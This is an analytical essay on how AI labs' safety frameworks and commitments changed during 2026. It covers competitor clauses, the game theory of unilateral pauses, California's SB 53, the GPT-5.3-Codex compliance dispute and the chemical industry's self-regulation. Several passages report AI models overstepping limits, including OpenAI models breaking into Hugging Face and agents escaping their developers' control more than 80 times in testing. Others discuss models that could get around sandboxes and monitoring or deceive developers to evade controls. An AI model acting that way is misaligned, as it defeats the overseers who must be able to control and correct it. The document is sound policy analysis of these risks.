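
Zhu's figures depend heavily on judgement. Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. Claude's maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the sample. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the share of changes that companies had not mentioned fell from 53 to 30 percent, while the headline figure barely changed.

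One of Zhu's main examples is also open to dispute. He compares Anthropic's old promise to pause with a new passage about interim safeguards in version 2.0 of its policy, and reports that Anthropic silently weakened the promise. But Anthropic still promised elsewhere in that version not to train models without adequate safeguards, and it said so in its changelog. Someone who compared the old promise with this other passage might find little change.

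### One threshold under two rubrics

Two careful studies treated the same edit to Google DeepMind's lower threshold for AI research differently. In version 2.0 of the company's framework, the threshold applied to a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, the model must have "been used" in this way, and progress must be "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

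Stelling and colleagues assessed how precisely a framework defines its thresholds. They lowered Google DeepMind's score because the new wording has neither a number nor a fixed period for comparison. The company's announcement did not affect the score because they assessed only the framework.

Zhu agreed that the threshold had become weaker, but he wanted to know whether readers could have learned of the change. They could tell from "sharpened" that the thresholds had changed, but not that this one had become vaguer, so he recorded the change as partly announced. It therefore counts as silent in his 64 percent figure but not in his 30 percent figure. Both versions would pass a yes-or-no test, such as whether the company has a threshold for AI research at all, so such a test would not show the change.

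Both studies focused on the removal of the "2x" figure, but the removal of the word "can" may matter more. Google no longer has to respond when a model is merely *able* to speed up research that much. The "2x" was only an example, and under Zhu's own rules, dropping an example is a material change only if it alters the rule it illustrates.

### What a score leaves out

If one lab makes ten demanding promises and keeps seven, while another makes two easy ones and keeps both, counting kept promises ranks the second lab higher, by 100 percent to 70. Scoring the text of the promises ranks the first lab higher, even if it kept none of them. xAI benefited from promising little when kept promises were counted. It never made the White House commitments, so it has no score in the study in which Apple, which did make them, came last with 13 percent.

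Vague promises are easy to keep for the same reason. The White House signatories promised to work on "protecting children", and Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step. Meta earned the point through its partnerships with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms hides some abuse. If Meta had promised to detect a certain share of abusive material, it might have broken that promise while protecting just as many children.

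Most counts also give every commitment the same weight. In Zhu's data, Microsoft's less frequent discussions of its framework and the end of Anthropic's duty to pause training each count as one weakened commitment. Weighting the commitments differently would help, but people who disagree about which dangers matter most will choose different weights.

Scorers who rely on published evidence miss what a company does in private, such as Google DeepMind's unpublished safety case for Deep Think. Reviews that use private evidence, such as METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report, need the company's permission and take far more work than scoring published documents. That is presumably why nobody has carried them out for a dozen companies at once.

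Commitments that have never been triggered are the hardest to score. Counting them as kept gives every lab credit for promises it has not had to act on. But a rubric that leaves them out would omit the most important promise in Meta's framework, which is to stop developing a model the company cannot make safe.

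## Can a lab bind itself while its rivals stay free?

Meta has promised to stop developing a model it cannot make safe, but it has never had to do so. Other labs doubt that a company with rivals should make such a promise. They argue that a lab that pauses alone loses customers, staff and influence while its competitors build the dangerous model anyway. When Anthropic dropped its duty to pause, an executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

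### Two labs and one decision

In an example with invented numbers, two evenly matched labs must each decide whether to pause work on a dangerous kind of model. A lab loses 10 by pausing. The extra safety benefits everyone, and it is worth 20 to each lab if both pause, 2 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The value is only 2 when one lab pauses because the other still builds the model.

If both pause, each gets 20 − 10 = 10. If only one pauses, it gets 2 − 10 = −8 and the other gets 2. If neither pauses, both get 0. The table gives the lab's result first and its rival's second.

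| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Lab pauses | 10, 10 | −8, 2 |
| Lab continues | 2, −8 | 0, 0 |

Suppose that if a lab's rival pauses, the lab gets 10 from pausing and 2 from continuing, and that if the rival continues, it gets −8 from pausing and 0 from continuing. The lab does best by matching its rival, so its decision depends on *p*, the probability that the rival will pause. On average, pausing is worth 10*p* − 8(1 − *p*), or 18*p* − 8, and continuing is worth 2*p*, so pausing is better when *p* is above one half. Two labs that would both prefer a joint pause can end up racing because neither expects the other to stop.

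With the same numbers, a lab that has promised to pause whatever happens loses 8 by keeping its promise if its rival continues. It will keep the promise only if it would lose more by breaking it, for instance through lost customers or resignations. If outsiders would notice a breach only half the time, the loss when they do notice has to be more than 16. But a lab that has promised to pause *if its rival does* will keep its word even without a penalty for breaking it, because once the rival has paused, pausing brings 10 and continuing brings 2. The lab only needs to know whether the rival has really paused.

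Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses a different model, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing even when the other stops. The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if pausing lowers a lab's payoff by 19. Each lab then gets 1 from a joint pause but 2 if it continues while the other pauses, so even a conditional promise needs a penalty of more than 1. Somebody therefore has to punish cheating, whereas if pausing lowers the payoff by 10, the labs mainly need to be able to trust each other.

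Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, has another reason for thinking the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he wrote that some companies close behind the leaders would see a lone pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". Such a company might value the safety from a joint pause at 5, not 20. Joining the pause would leave it with −5, so it keeps going whatever the careful lab does, and the careful lab's promise to pause if the other company pauses never takes effect.

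### Why a lab breaks a promise it meant to keep

A lab can make a promise sincerely and still have good reason to break it later. Suppose that in 2023 a lab sees a one-in-four chance that its promise will one day require it to pause alone, which would lose it 8 units of value. The expected loss from the promise is 2 units. If making the promise immediately brings 3 units, through goodwill from legislators and applications from researchers who care about safety, the lab expects a net gain even if it fully intends to keep its word. If three years later it does have to pause alone, it will lose 8 units by keeping the promise, and it has already received the 3 units from making it.

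Economists call this time inconsistency. The lab's aims haven't changed, and it knew this might happen, but the choice that was best in advance is no longer best when the time comes. If legislators and researchers expect this, they won't reward the promise. A lab that wants the reward therefore has a reason to make its promise hard to break, as Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens. Karnofsky wrote that people had taken Anthropic's old policy for this kind of binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for the impression.

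Karnofsky defends the change by saying that Anthropic had learned the promise was a bad one. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would need protection from state-backed hackers. He thought providing that protection would require a pause, possibly of years, or something close to a pause. He argued that a company that paused in what he called the "grey zone", where it can show neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous, would seem to be raising a false alarm.

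Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a lab changed its plan because it learned something or because its promise became hard to keep. It helps to ask what the lab could have known when it made the promise. METR warned in 2023 that careful developers might slow down while careless ones rushed forward, so labs could have foreseen the problem of competition. But the length of the grey zone seems to have surprised people, including Karnofsky.

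Large penalties for breaking a safety plan also strengthen a lab's incentive not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold, unless somebody outside the company measures the model's capabilities. Karnofsky wrote of "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

### The competitor clauses, word by word

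Competitor clauses are the labs' way around this problem, but their wording varies a great deal.

Labs mostly don't consider their rivals when they judge how dangerous a model is. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice weapon-maker with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares misuse with a world without generative AI. For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic gives the example of comparing with a world that has only the best models of 2023. A lab therefore cannot call its model harmless on the grounds that a competitor's model already gives the same help. Labs do consider competitors at the next step, when they decide which safeguards the model needs.

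| Lab | What the lab must find | What it may or must then do | If it can't tell what rivals are doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival has an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, on three conditions | Keeps its safeguards |
| Anthropic | It is clearly ahead, or all relevant rivals are careful | Must delay until it can make its own case for safety, or match its rivals' | Has no duty to delay |
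| Google DeepMind | Similar models elsewhere have few safeguards or weak security | May treat its own release as adding little risk, or accept weaker security | Decides on other grounds |

OpenAI wrote its clause, headed "Marginal risk", as a permission. It must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released such a model, so a rumour or a forecast is not enough. It may then lower its safeguards in that area of risk only if:

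- it judges that this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to back this up.

OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". But the condition ties OpenAI's safeguards to those of a careless rival rather than to a fixed standard. If OpenAI's safeguards score 100 on some scale and a rival releases a model with safeguards at 40, OpenAI could lower its own to 41. If another rival then releases one at 20, OpenAI could go down to 21. Only the condition about overall risk prevents this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

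OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other factors, "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning equally capable models from other companies and what is publicly known about their safeguards. The three conditions don't apply to this judgement, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce it.

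Anthropic must do more only if it has evidence, whereas OpenAI needs evidence to do less. Anthropic concedes in its appendix on competitors that in many cases "we will not have enough information" to know whether a scenario applies. Its duty to match careful rivals requires strong evidence about *all* competitors that have, or will soon have, a highly capable model. If there are five of them and Anthropic is 90 percent sure of each, independently, it is only 59 percent sure of all five. In the two-lab example a pause is worthwhile at anything above 50 percent, so the clause can fail to require a worthwhile pause.

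Anthropic's commitments to delay also cover the situations in which delay would hurt it least. A lab that is far ahead risks little by waiting, and a promise to delay if all rivals are being careful needs no penalty to enforce it. Karnofsky described these commitments as an attempt to signal intentions, not to solve the coordination problem, and thought both their benefits and their drawbacks were "pretty low". If Anthropic found a way to be confident that its models would not cause a catastrophe through misalignment, he expected it to say so publicly or offer the evidence to other companies in private. Rivals could then match it, and the commitment that depends on their being careful would start to have an effect.

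Google DeepMind's framework has no separate section on competitors. Google DeepMind (2025) called security "a collective-action problem", and an earlier version of the framework warned that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The overview of version 3.0 omits that sentence, but the detailed rules still take other developers' safeguards into account. Under version 3.1, if similar models elsewhere have few safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It can also choose only to match the security others apply to similar models, whereas OpenAI's clause requires it to do better than the careless rival.

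Google considers rivals' safeguards in only some of its decisions. They are not on its list of considerations when it decides whether to release a model that could speed up AI research, or to use one internally for high-risk work, though they still count for security. The difference makes sense because a terrorist refused by one chatbot can turn to another, so a single company's refusal may achieve little. But a model that sabotages Google's own research is just as dangerous whatever a competitor's model does.

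Meta's risk thresholds can depend on rivals' models. Its 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* based the thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, while the 2026 version uses that phrase only for the critical level. If another company's model already made the attack possible, Meta could argue that its own did not uniquely enable it. Meta's model could still be high risk, which requires only that it "substantially contribute" to an attack, so Meta would need safeguards before releasing it. Meta also promises to secure a critical model's weights only as far as is "commercially practicable", which could depend on competition.

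### Has a lab ever used its clause?

No lab appears to have formally invoked a competitor clause. OpenAI would have had to tell the public if it had, so its silence is some evidence that it hasn't, but doesn't show how much weight its advisers have given to rivals' models when judging safeguards. Google DeepMind could have relied on its wording on competitors in an unpublished assessment without anyone outside noticing. Anthropic does not seem to have announced that either of its duties to delay applies, even after it declared its threshold for automated AI research met in November.

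Anthropic's old policy had an escape clause, but the company rewrote the policy without ever using it. METR had wanted any lab that used such a clause to disclose that it had done so. Karnofsky considered keeping the old promise until Anthropic had to invoke the exception. He decided against it partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans to work from. He also doubted that invoking it would alarm anyone, and feared that other developers would learn only that they could scrap such commitments once they became "sufficiently inconvenient".

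He may be right about the reaction, and withdrawing a promise early is more honest than keeping it in the policy while planning to break it. But the rewrite also meant that Anthropic would not have to say that a particular model was dangerous and that it was going ahead because of a particular rival. The new policy keeps a milder form of this disclosure. Karnofsky wrote that if Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, it must explain in its Risk Report how its abilities and safeguards compare with those of competitors, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

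### Do labs exaggerate the cost of stopping?

The case against pausing alone depends on setting the loss from a pause at 10. If the loss is *c*, pausing is worthwhile when *p*, the chance that the rival will join, is above (*c* − 2)/16. With a loss of 6, that chance only has to be above one in four. With a loss below 2, a lab should pause even if it is certain to be alone.

Some critics think being careful sets a lab back no more than that. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, argued that labs invest far too little in alignment and that moving more resources there would be "selfishly good for the individual labs". He expected it to increase their sales, even if it slowed their progress a little. He was writing about shifting resources, not stopping, and he had thought a compulsory pause premature until OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Still, his argument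 applies to much of what labs did in 2026, when they moved engineers from new products to security.

The length of the pause also matters. Karnofsky was arguing against a pause that might last years. If a ten-month pause means a loss of 10 and the loss grows evenly over time, a six-week pause means a loss of about 1.4. That is less than the gain of 2 from a lone pause, provided the short pause does as much good as the long one. This is plausible when the lab has a specific hole to close and would suffer from leaving it open.

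Critics also argue that leaders set norms. The example assumes that the labs choose without seeing each other's decision. If one lab pauses first and in public, a rival with the same payoffs does best by following, and both get 10. If the rival only might follow, pausing first is still the better choice when the chance of that is above four in nine, assuming that the rival would otherwise have continued. Karnofsky expected the opposite reaction. He thought that in the politics of early 2026, a company that stopped to raise the alarm would "look deluded and over-alarmist" and help its competitors to raise money and recruit. He added that the leader in a race can most credibly propose that everyone slow down, so a lab that falls behind loses influence over whether that happens.

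The strongest of the three objections is that competitor clauses allow a race. A lab that asks how much risk its own model adds takes its rivals' behaviour as given. In the table, it looks only at the column in which the rival continues, where its own pause adds 2. If both labs reason this way, each correctly finds that its restraint would achieve little, and together they lose the 20. Google DeepMind's wording is the most vulnerable to this problem, because two companies could each cite the other's weak safeguards. OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's slows the decline, and its duty to announce the change gives others a chance to object.

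The slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026 came during a close race. On 30 July, Axios reported that OpenAI had just paused alone after the Hugging Face breach, in the same article that described a growing view that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone." OpenAI's pause shows that a lab could stop alone, at least for weeks and after an alarming incident.

The same may not be true of a lab that pauses alone for a year. Karnofsky predicted in February that this sort of policy would not lead any leading company to slow down significantly by itself, and that has held up fairly well. Anthropic's policy does not appear to have required its pauses, and OpenAI's framework accounts for only part of what OpenAI stopped. There is also little sign that either lab paused because the other did, since each had just discovered that its own models had attacked real systems.

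### What lab employees asked the government for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures by the next day and more than 1,300 later, according to the Center for American Progress. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

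The signatories wrote that AI research might soon be automated, and that progress could then speed up "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They said society might need the option to buy time, but that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

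The AI workers described in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later, with a third party's support. Experts told Nolan that the labs want neutral, government-backed rules that apply to every company at once, with someone to verify that a slowdown is happening.

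In the two-lab example, a lab can use a conditional promise only if it can verify that its rival has stopped. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI and supported the statement, wanted to start with more openness inside the United States about training, internal use and the pace of progress, and then build verifiable international agreements. Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors and so gives companies another reason to want a government involved.

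The statement did not specify the tools. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* used "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, may build AI above a given level of ability. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the statement far too soft. He welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time, but compared the opening, which called a better future "not guaranteed", to engineers praising a bridge that many experts expect to collapse. Mowshowitz defended the vagueness as necessary to get so many senior people to sign.

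Support varied by company. A tally on the first evening, based on LinkedIn staff counts, found that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google and DeepMind's. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. A single absent company can matter a great deal if the others will slow down only when everyone does. The signatories were also worried about countries, which means even more parties would have to agree.

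The statement doesn't commit any lab to pausing if the others pause, even though in the example that is the only promise a lab would keep without a penalty for breaking it.

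## Does the law now hold labs to what they publish?

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine them if they don't. A lab that promises to pause even if its competitors don't will probably need such a penalty to make it keep its word. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027, and the European Union already has its own rules. But the three American states let labs decide most of what their frameworks say, so a company can stay within the law by promising less.

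### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, places its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

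The company must describe its approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards and its internal use of models. The law doesn't set the thresholds or safeguards. The company must also describe how it uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an audit.

The other main duties are:

- *Changes.* Within 30 days of a material change to its framework, the company must publish the new text and a justification. It must review the framework at least once a year.
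- *Releases.* By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.
- *Internal use.* It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
- *Incidents.* It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
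- *Honesty.* It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For the smallest company covered, one violation would cost at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A large lab could earn far more than the penalty by releasing a model a few weeks early.

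Even so, the law would now prohibit some earlier releases if the models were above its computing threshold. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and xAI did the same with Grok 4. Google's argument that its release was experimental would help only if users were given the model mainly to develop or evaluate it, which is hard to claim of a product open to the public. Meta's unannounced edit to its framework in March 2025 would now probably need a published justification too, though the law does not define the "material" changes that require one.

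The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Most categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, so they would not cover OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. One category might, because it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to bring it out and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Outsiders can't easily find out whether a lab has reported such an incident, since the reports are exempt from public records requests. The state will start publishing anonymised summaries in 2027.

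The protection for whistleblowers may therefore matter more than the fine. Employees who assess or manage the risk of these incidents can tell the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe their company has broken the law, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. The former staff and anonymous sources who spoke about OpenAI's 20 percent computing pledge had no such legal protection.

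### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could examine evidence that the public doesn't see, such as Google DeepMind's safety case for Deep Think.

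The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever their own policies contain. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance. A lab that signs the code's safety chapter promises to write a framework, follow it, record and explain changes, and share it with the EU's AI Office. It must also report serious incidents, with deadlines that depend on the harm, and normally have independent evaluators test its models. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

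A lab could fully follow a weak framework and still break European law if the Commission found that the framework did not reduce the risks enough. California's law gives the attorney general no comparable power to reject a framework as too weak. However, the public may see less of the European documents, because a lab can publish a summary and give the full version only to the regulator.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

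OpenAI faced the first public allegation under SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for hacking. The threshold table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for a model at that level if the company uses it internally on a large scale.

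The Midas Project, the watchdog that also tracked xAI's missed deadline, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI bases its defence on a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), where it wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the safeguards only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this autonomy.

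The words "in conjunction with" do appear in the same row of the framework, but in the column that describes the risk. There, OpenAI says that a model with both abilities might get around OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring, and so undermine its control over every other risk. This supports OpenAI's account of why it wanted the safeguards, but the column that lists what OpenAI must do doesn't include the condition that a model have both abilities. Another table in the framework already suggests requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that has long-range autonomy and is High in any category. If OpenAI's reading is right, the rule for hacking adds almost nothing to that.

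Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, wrote on X that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The critics' reading fits the text better. The Midas Project also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

The evidence on autonomy was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw it still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the problems in the security company Irregular's test of planning multi-stage attacks. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and was relying on indirect measures.

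OpenAI classed the model as High because it could not rule out that level of hacking ability, but for autonomy it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards. It also conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which checked the model's actions only afterwards, would not have been adequate for a formal report on such safeguards. So OpenAI did not claim to have met the rule as its critics read it, and whether it complied depended on its own interpretation. The immediate danger may still have been small, since OpenAI's monitoring suggested the model had little tendency to misbehave.

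### What the state did

In February, the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no fine or court ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. OpenAI promised to clarify its meaning in future versions of the framework but had not published one by early December.

The Hugging Face break-in in July weakened OpenAI's position. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, who pointed out that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked, "where are the safeguards now?" Those models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so their behaviour doesn't show what that model could do. But even on OpenAI's reading of its rule, the company would now need the safeguards if it used such models internally on a large scale. The rule's wording also doesn't settle whether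 a hacking test counts as large-scale use.

In September the Midas Project alleged further violations. OpenAI had published a new document for legal purposes in May, with risk tiers for different dangers. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had published no risk tiers in the system cards for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied.

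This allegation is hard to judge. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it set no tiers for manipulation. That is a looser commitment than the one Forlini describes, which was to give each new model a tier in all four categories of risk. However, SB 53 separately requires a developer to publish a summary of the assessments it carries out under its framework. If OpenAI assessed whether people might lose control of Astra, it had to summarise the result by the day of release. If it did not assess this, it is hard to see how it followed its framework, in which OpenAI said it currently estimates that risk. OpenAI could answer that the alignment tests in its system card were the summary, because the law accepts a system card for this purpose.

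California went to court over Hugging Face, but mainly on other grounds. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the state announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September. It sued the company on 16 November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company obstructed the investigation.

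The complaint's first page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. One likely reason is that those laws offer stronger remedies. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. SB 53 offers only a fine. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and that the company has engaged constructively with the state.

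If the state wins on the claim that OpenAI misled people, older consumer law may pose a greater legal risk to labs than the new AI law. A company could then be sued for describing its safety practices inaccurately, even in a document it calls voluntary. SB 53 also bans any misleading statement by a developer about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### Separate documents for the law

OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their legal frameworks separate from their voluntary ones. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, as its framework under the California law. The document also serves as the public summary of its EU framework. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that its Preparedness Framework includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements".

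There are practical reasons for this. The two laws require a company to cover subjects, such as incident reports, that a policy on dangerous abilities need not include. They also apply only above certain amounts of computing power, while a lab may want to test a smaller model that might be dangerous. But the commitments in the documents differ.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
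|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Highest level of hacking ability | Halt development until a safeguards standard exists | No release unless the remaining risk is acceptable; no halt |
| Large-scale internal use of a model that is High for hacking | Safeguards against misalignment | No matching rule |
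| Loss of human control | No threshold of its own, apart from self-improvement | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" |
| Manipulation | Not tracked | Covered, but without tiers |
| A careless rival | May lower safeguards, on conditions | No such clause |

The legal document covers smaller disasters and more kinds of danger than the voluntary one, and it gives OpenAI no exception when competitors are careless. But the two commitments that caused OpenAI the most trouble in 2026, the halt clause and the rule about misalignment safeguards, are only in the voluntary document. The legal document defines its highest tier for hacking almost exactly as the voluntary one defines its Critical level, but it doesn't require OpenAI to halt development at that tier.

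Astra reached the Critical level after the legal framework came out, so even if OpenAI failed to halt development as it had promised, California would struggle to show that this broke SB 53. The state could argue that the voluntary promises in the older Preparedness Framework still count, because OpenAI wrote that the two documents "together" describe its practices and refers readers to the older one for details of how it makes decisions. No court appears to have decided this. In February, Nolan reported the Midas Project's claim that the Preparedness Framework's commitments had become legally binding, but by July, after OpenAI had published the legal framework, Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment.

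Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "our voluntary framework" and handles the requirements of California's SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". The policy is about the most extreme harms, such as threats to humanity's existence, so its threshold for a catastrophe is much higher than SB 53's. Its appendix on delaying development and its safety goals with target dates are therefore unlikely to be enforceable under SB 53 unless Anthropic repeats them in its SB 53 framework.

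A separate legal document can also fill gaps in a lab's voluntary policy. When Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it listed cyberattacks among the risks covered. The table of dangerous abilities in its voluntary policy has no entry for them, although they are the danger that led Anthropic to hold back Mythos.

### Complying by lowering the standard

Suppose the framework a lab publishes under California's law forbids it to release a model until outside testers have failed to break its safeguards, and the testers succeed a week before launch. If the lab releases the model anyway, it breaks the law. If it first changes the rule so that it only has to consult the testers, it can release the model the next day. It then has up to 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons for the change, and the law sets no standard for how good those reasons must be.

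Johnston, who has accused OpenAI of breaking the law, described the standard to Forlini in similar terms: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 would have met this standard even if the old duty to pause had been part of its legal framework, because Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons together, which is more than the law requires. So a lab may still loosen its promises under SB 53 if it does so openly, though a silent revision can be unlawful.

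The law may also discourage firm promises. The attorney general can enforce "we will halt" much more easily than "where appropriate", so a lab's lawyers have good reason to prefer the vaguer wording and keep firm promises in a voluntary document. Some duties apply whatever a lab writes, such as reporting on each new model and protecting whistleblowers. But these mostly help the public learn what a lab is doing, and do little to make it take further precautions.

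### What happened in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry also had shared rules with no penalty for ignoring them. Its trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989, a few years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes of practice on subjects such as preventing pollution, but at first nobody from outside checked whether they did.

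Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions reports that several thousand US chemical facilities had to file with the government from 1987 to 1996, and weighted the chemicals by toxicity. They then compared each facility with others of its size and type to see whether members' facilities improved faster than the rest.

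Companies that joined the programme tended to pollute more than their peers to begin with, and King and Lenox found that they then improved more slowly than non-members. One explanation is that the programme let dirtier companies share the reputation of cleaner ones without doing the same work. The study was not an experiment, and members may have differed from non-members in ways that the data do not show. The programme may also have led the whole industry to improve, which comparing members with non-members would miss.

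In the 2000s the association began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. This dealt with the most obvious weakness, that members could simply claim to follow the codes. But the auditors check whether a company has suitable procedures and uses them, not how much it pollutes. King and Lenox's data end before the change, so their result is evidence only about self-regulation without checks or penalties.

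Labs under SB 53 are better constrained than those early members were, because a lab can be fined for breaking its own rules. Illinois will add the outside auditor. But if the auditor only checks whether a lab follows its own framework, the auditor won't flag commitments that were weak to begin with.

### Rules that a lab could not rewrite

Legislators could instead set some of the rules themselves. In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including the compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps to build its successors. A lab could not shorten this wait by editing its own framework, and its rivals would have to wait too. This is still only a proposal, and Congress could also weaken the existing rules by passing a law that overrides all or part of SB 53.

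## Does committing to a plan matter more than making one?

The American state laws make a lab follow its own framework but let the lab rewrite it, so a lab can drop most of the promises in its safety plan whenever it wants. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its plan, thinks such plans are still valuable because much of their benefit comes from setting public goals and working towards them. His critics think planning changes little unless the lab has something to lose by falling short.

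### Four ways a plan could change what a lab does

| Effect | How it works | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| It binds | Breaking the promise would hurt the lab | The lab gives up something valuable because of a rule it would rather escape |
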